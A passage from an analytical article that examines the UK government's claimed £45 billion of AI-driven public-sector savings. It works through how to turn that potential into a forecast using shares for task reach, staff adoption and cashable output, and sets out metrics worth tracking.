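The government defends the £45 billion figure as a long-term potential rather than a plan, and HM Treasury has treated it that way. In April 2025 a peer asked whether the official fiscal forecasts included the savings. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Lord Livermore, said the figure represented long-term potential benefits and fiscal judgements were for the independent Office for Budget Responsibility. The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, left out the £45 billion. Asked why, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, also called it a long-term estimate and pointed to a separate target for departments to save at least 5% by 2028–29.

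An estimate of potential savings across the whole public sector can help officials decide where to look for savings, but it cannot show what one project will save. Ministers have nevertheless used such estimates to defend particular policies. In November 2025 an MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how digital identity cards would save the government money on right-to-work checks, which employers already carry out. The minister, Ian Murray, cited the "potentially £45 billion-worth" of savings from technology across government.

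In its June 2026 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee referred to a "supposed" £45 billion saving. It said such optimism undermines the government's case, demoralises civil servants and leads them to learn that over-optimism is rewarded. The criticism applies more to how ministers have used the estimate than to the analysis behind it, which the government had described as incomplete.

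Gilbert would have preferred the target to be a list of 15 to 25 specific projects, each with an estimate of what it would achieve. She divided the £45 billion into some early, easy gains that don't rely on legacy systems and a "long tail" of projects that might take a year and a half to save 1%. If she is right, some savings should come soon even without modernisation, and then savings should grow more slowly.

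Some of the £45 billion may also have little to do with AI. Richard Pope, a former civil servant who gave evidence alongside Gilbert, described a new planning system that had saved councils a lot of time through better design. He didn't think it contained any AI. A forecaster who credits AI with every digital saving will overestimate how much departments lose by adopting AI late.

### Savings with a deadline

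The 5% target has a deadline, and there is a cost if departments miss it. The IFS reports that the plans include almost £14 billion of efficiencies in public services by 2028–29 (£9 billion of them in the NHS) and another £2 billion from central administration. These savings total about a third of the £45 billion and can come from any source, including better management and selling buildings.

Even these plans are ambitious. The IFS calculates that they imply productivity growth of 1% a year, compared with 0.7% a year in the 2010s and 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019. The 2021 Spending Review had also planned 5% savings over three years. To provide the services it intends in 2028–29, the government will need an extra £9 billion if it achieves only half of the planned improvement, or £18 billion if it achieves none of it.

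The same growth rates suggest roughly how long the £45 billion of savings would take. Saving 4–7% of spending without cutting services requires productivity to rise by about 4–7.5%. That would take six to ten years at the pace of the 2010s, or 20 to 36 years at the average pace since 1997. Both estimates assume that all the growth comes from digitisation, so they are optimistic unless AI makes public service productivity grow faster than it has before.

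Ministers have already lowered another AI forecast. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan said AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the research firm Public First, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's own central estimate is now £120 billion, 70% less, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*.

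The two figures measure slightly different things. Public First estimated the "value" that generative AI could create, while the government estimated the increase in gross value added, a standard measure of what an economy produces. Narayan called the new estimates "hugely uncertain" and gave a range of £55 billion to £140 billion for AI adoption and data investment. The central figure is near the top of that range, which suggests that the actual gain could fall short of it by more than it could exceed it.

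### Rebuilding the £36 billion

To turn the potential saving into a forecast, multiply it by the share of tasks that AI can reach on present systems, the share of staff who use the tools, and the share of saved time that becomes extra output. With illustrative shares of 50%, 60% and 50%, the result is

£36 billion × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = £5.4 billion a year

Nobody has measured these shares for the whole public sector. The first is particularly hard to estimate, because the official data on legacy systems do not show which records an AI tool can read. The next table shows the effect of changing one share at a time, then all three together.

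| Share varied | Annual saving at the low value | Annual saving at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within reach: 30% or 80% | £3.2 billion | £8.6 billion |
| Staff using the tools: 30% or 90% | £2.7 billion | £8.1 billion |
| Saved time turned into output: 25% or 75% | £2.7 billion | £8.1 billion |
| All three | £0.8 billion | £19.4 billion |

The three shares are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest, and even the best case is only a little over half of £36 billion. If the true potential is £72 billion, every figure in the table doubles.

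The table also gives a rough value for modernisation. Raising the share of tasks within reach from 50% to 80% adds £3.2 billion a year if 60% of staff use the tools and half of the saved time becomes output. The same improvement adds £0.8 billion if those shares are 30% and 25%, and £7.3 billion if they are 90% and 75%. Connecting systems is therefore worth about nine times as much where more staff use the tools and managers turn more of the saved time into output. These figures exclude what the new systems would save without AI, such as time spent retyping.

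Multiplying national averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are two equally large departments. In one, the tool can be used for every task and all the staff use it, while in the other it can't be used for any task and nobody uses it. On average, the tool can be used for half the tasks and half the staff use it, so multiplying the averages gives 25% of the potential time saving. The true figure is 50%, because all the use is in the department where the tool works. A forecaster should therefore estimate each department, or preferably each service, separately and add up the results.

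The method would also reduce the £36 billion twice for the same obstacle if DSIT's analysts had already left out tasks that old systems prevent AI from doing. Clark's letter described the figure as a maximum potential, which suggests that it includes those tasks, but the government would have to publish more detail for forecasters to be sure.

Costs matter much more after the adjustment. If licences, checking systems and maintenance cost £2 billion a year, they would take up 6% of a £36 billion saving but 37% of a £5.4 billion one. A senior DSIT official told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government plans to spend £20 billion on digital technology, data and modernising services over the current spending review period, about double the previous amount. Some of that money will keep existing services running or improve security, so a forecaster can't subtract all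 of it from the AI savings.

Only part of the £5.4 billion would be cashable. A hospital that uses the saved time to treat more patients, for example, frees no money for the Treasury.

### Adding a start date

The £5.4 billion of savings would build up gradually. If it does so in ten equal yearly steps from 2027–28, AI would save about £0.5 billion in the first year and £1.1 billion in 2028–29, or about 8% of the £14 billion of service efficiencies planned for 2028–29. If it builds up over five years instead, AI would save £2.2 billion in 2028–29, or about 15%. Both percentages are a little too high, because the £36 billion includes schools and English councils, for which the IFS found no such efficiency targets.

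If savings built up steadily over the ten years, they would total about £30 billion before discounting for delay. They would total £54 billion if the full £5.4 billion a year began immediately, and £27 billion if there were no savings for five years and the full amount each year after that. A forecast that gives only the final annual figure does not show these differences.

Forecasts should use a later start date for savings that depend on new systems. Drafting and search tools could produce savings within a year or two, but the extra £3.2 billion from bringing 80% of tasks within reach of AI would not begin to arrive until departments connect their systems. If a department never does so, a forecast of any length should exclude its share of the £3.2 billion.

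### Forecasts of capability have been too low

AI has improved faster than most people predicted. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. AI experts did better than superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), but both groups underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

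Those results are a reason to raise forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people will use it at work or what their employers will gain. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and use is growing gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

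Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were already at $100 billion in July. Customers were therefore buying more AI than forecasters expected, even though many workers rarely used it. This is possible because a small number of heavy users can account for a lot of spending.

A forecaster should make separate predictions for four things: what AI can do, whether staff have access to it, whether they use it regularly, and whether output per staff hour rises. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the next. Gilbert told MPs about an AI system that passed its pilot evaluation and was supported by the Prime Minister, the Secretary of State and the senior official in charge. The department's digital and data team did not want it, and the department never put it into service. A forecast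 based on the pilot would have been right about what the system could do but would have overestimated staff access, use and output.

The definition of use can change a forecast as much as any of these obstacles. If British public employees matched Gallup's figure for occasional use among American workers, the £5.4 billion would fall to £4.8 billion, and if they matched its figure for daily use, it would fall to £1.4 billion. American workers are an imperfect guide to British officials, but the difference shows why a forecast that "half of staff will use AI" means little unless it specifies how often.

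Better models could still raise the savings substantially. An AI agent that can operate old systems through their screens puts a larger share of tasks within reach before anyone replaces those systems. If better models doubled the potential to £72 billion and brought 80% of tasks within reach, the forecast would rise from £5.4 billion to about £17 billion, even if just as many staff used the tools and they used the time saved in the same way.

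Connected AI could also make adoption depend less on whether individual caseworkers choose to use it. If a department sets a tool to process every incoming claim, the share of claims it handles could jump from almost none to nearly all in a few months. A forecast based on the slow spread of office assistants would not account for this jump. The department would still have to approve the tool, and its managers would have to find useful work for the staff or employ fewer of them.

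Past forecasts of government savings have often been too high. The six completed American modernisation projects that auditors could assess were on course to achieve 18% of their expected savings, although one mainframe accounted for most of the shortfall. Forecasters have good reason to expect government savings to fall short of predictions even as AI models exceed them.

### What to track

Public figures on AI tend to cover what is easy to count, such as licences or pilots. For each part of a forecast, the table lists a measure worth following and a common substitute that can mislead.

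| Part of the forecast | Measure to follow | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Errors on a random sample of a department's own past cases | Scores on general tests |
| Tasks within reach | Share of cases where the tool can read and update every record it needs | Share of systems that count as legacy |
| Access | Staff and services with permission to use the tool on live cases | Number of pilots |
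| Regular use | Share of cases that the tool handles each week | Staff who have ever tried it |
| Productivity | Correct decisions per staff hour, including checking | Users' own estimates of minutes saved |
| Cashable savings | Spending and staffing after the tool arrives, for the same workload | Savings in the business case |

The British government has planned some of these measures. Emily Middleton, then a DSIT director general, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2025 that officials might track how many people use a digital service, how many complete it and what each transaction costs. They were also testing a dashboard to compare departments' legacy systems, security and service performance. A fall in the cost per transaction would be useful evidence if officials also check whether the decisions are right.

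According to its *Performance review of digital spend*, HM Treasury wants departments to agree on outcome measures and evaluation plans for their digital spending, so that it can use the results in the 2027 spending review. The spending review will be a good test of whether savings from AI are real. If ministers cut a department's budget because of AI, the saving is probably real as long as the service does not get worse, but longer waiting times would mean they had cut the service.

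The government has promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce to modernise old systems across departments, UK Parliament reported. A plan alone should not change a forecast much. Forecasters would have better reason to raise the share of tasks within reach of AI if departments connected more live services and switched off more old systems.

The Office for National Statistics is also preparing a separate account of AI in the British economy, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The account should improve estimates of how much AI the country produces and uses, but forecasts for a particular benefit or hospital service will still need figures from the organisation that runs it.

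A forecaster should decide in advance how new figures will change the forecast. For example, if a department reports that its AI tool can now update records in 70% of cases instead of 50%, the forecast for that department should rise by 40%, provided that use and output per hour saved stay the same. If weekly use then doubles but correct decisions per staff hour do not rise within two years, the forecaster should assume that a smaller share of saved time becomes output, unless the department can show that the saved hours went into repairing its data.
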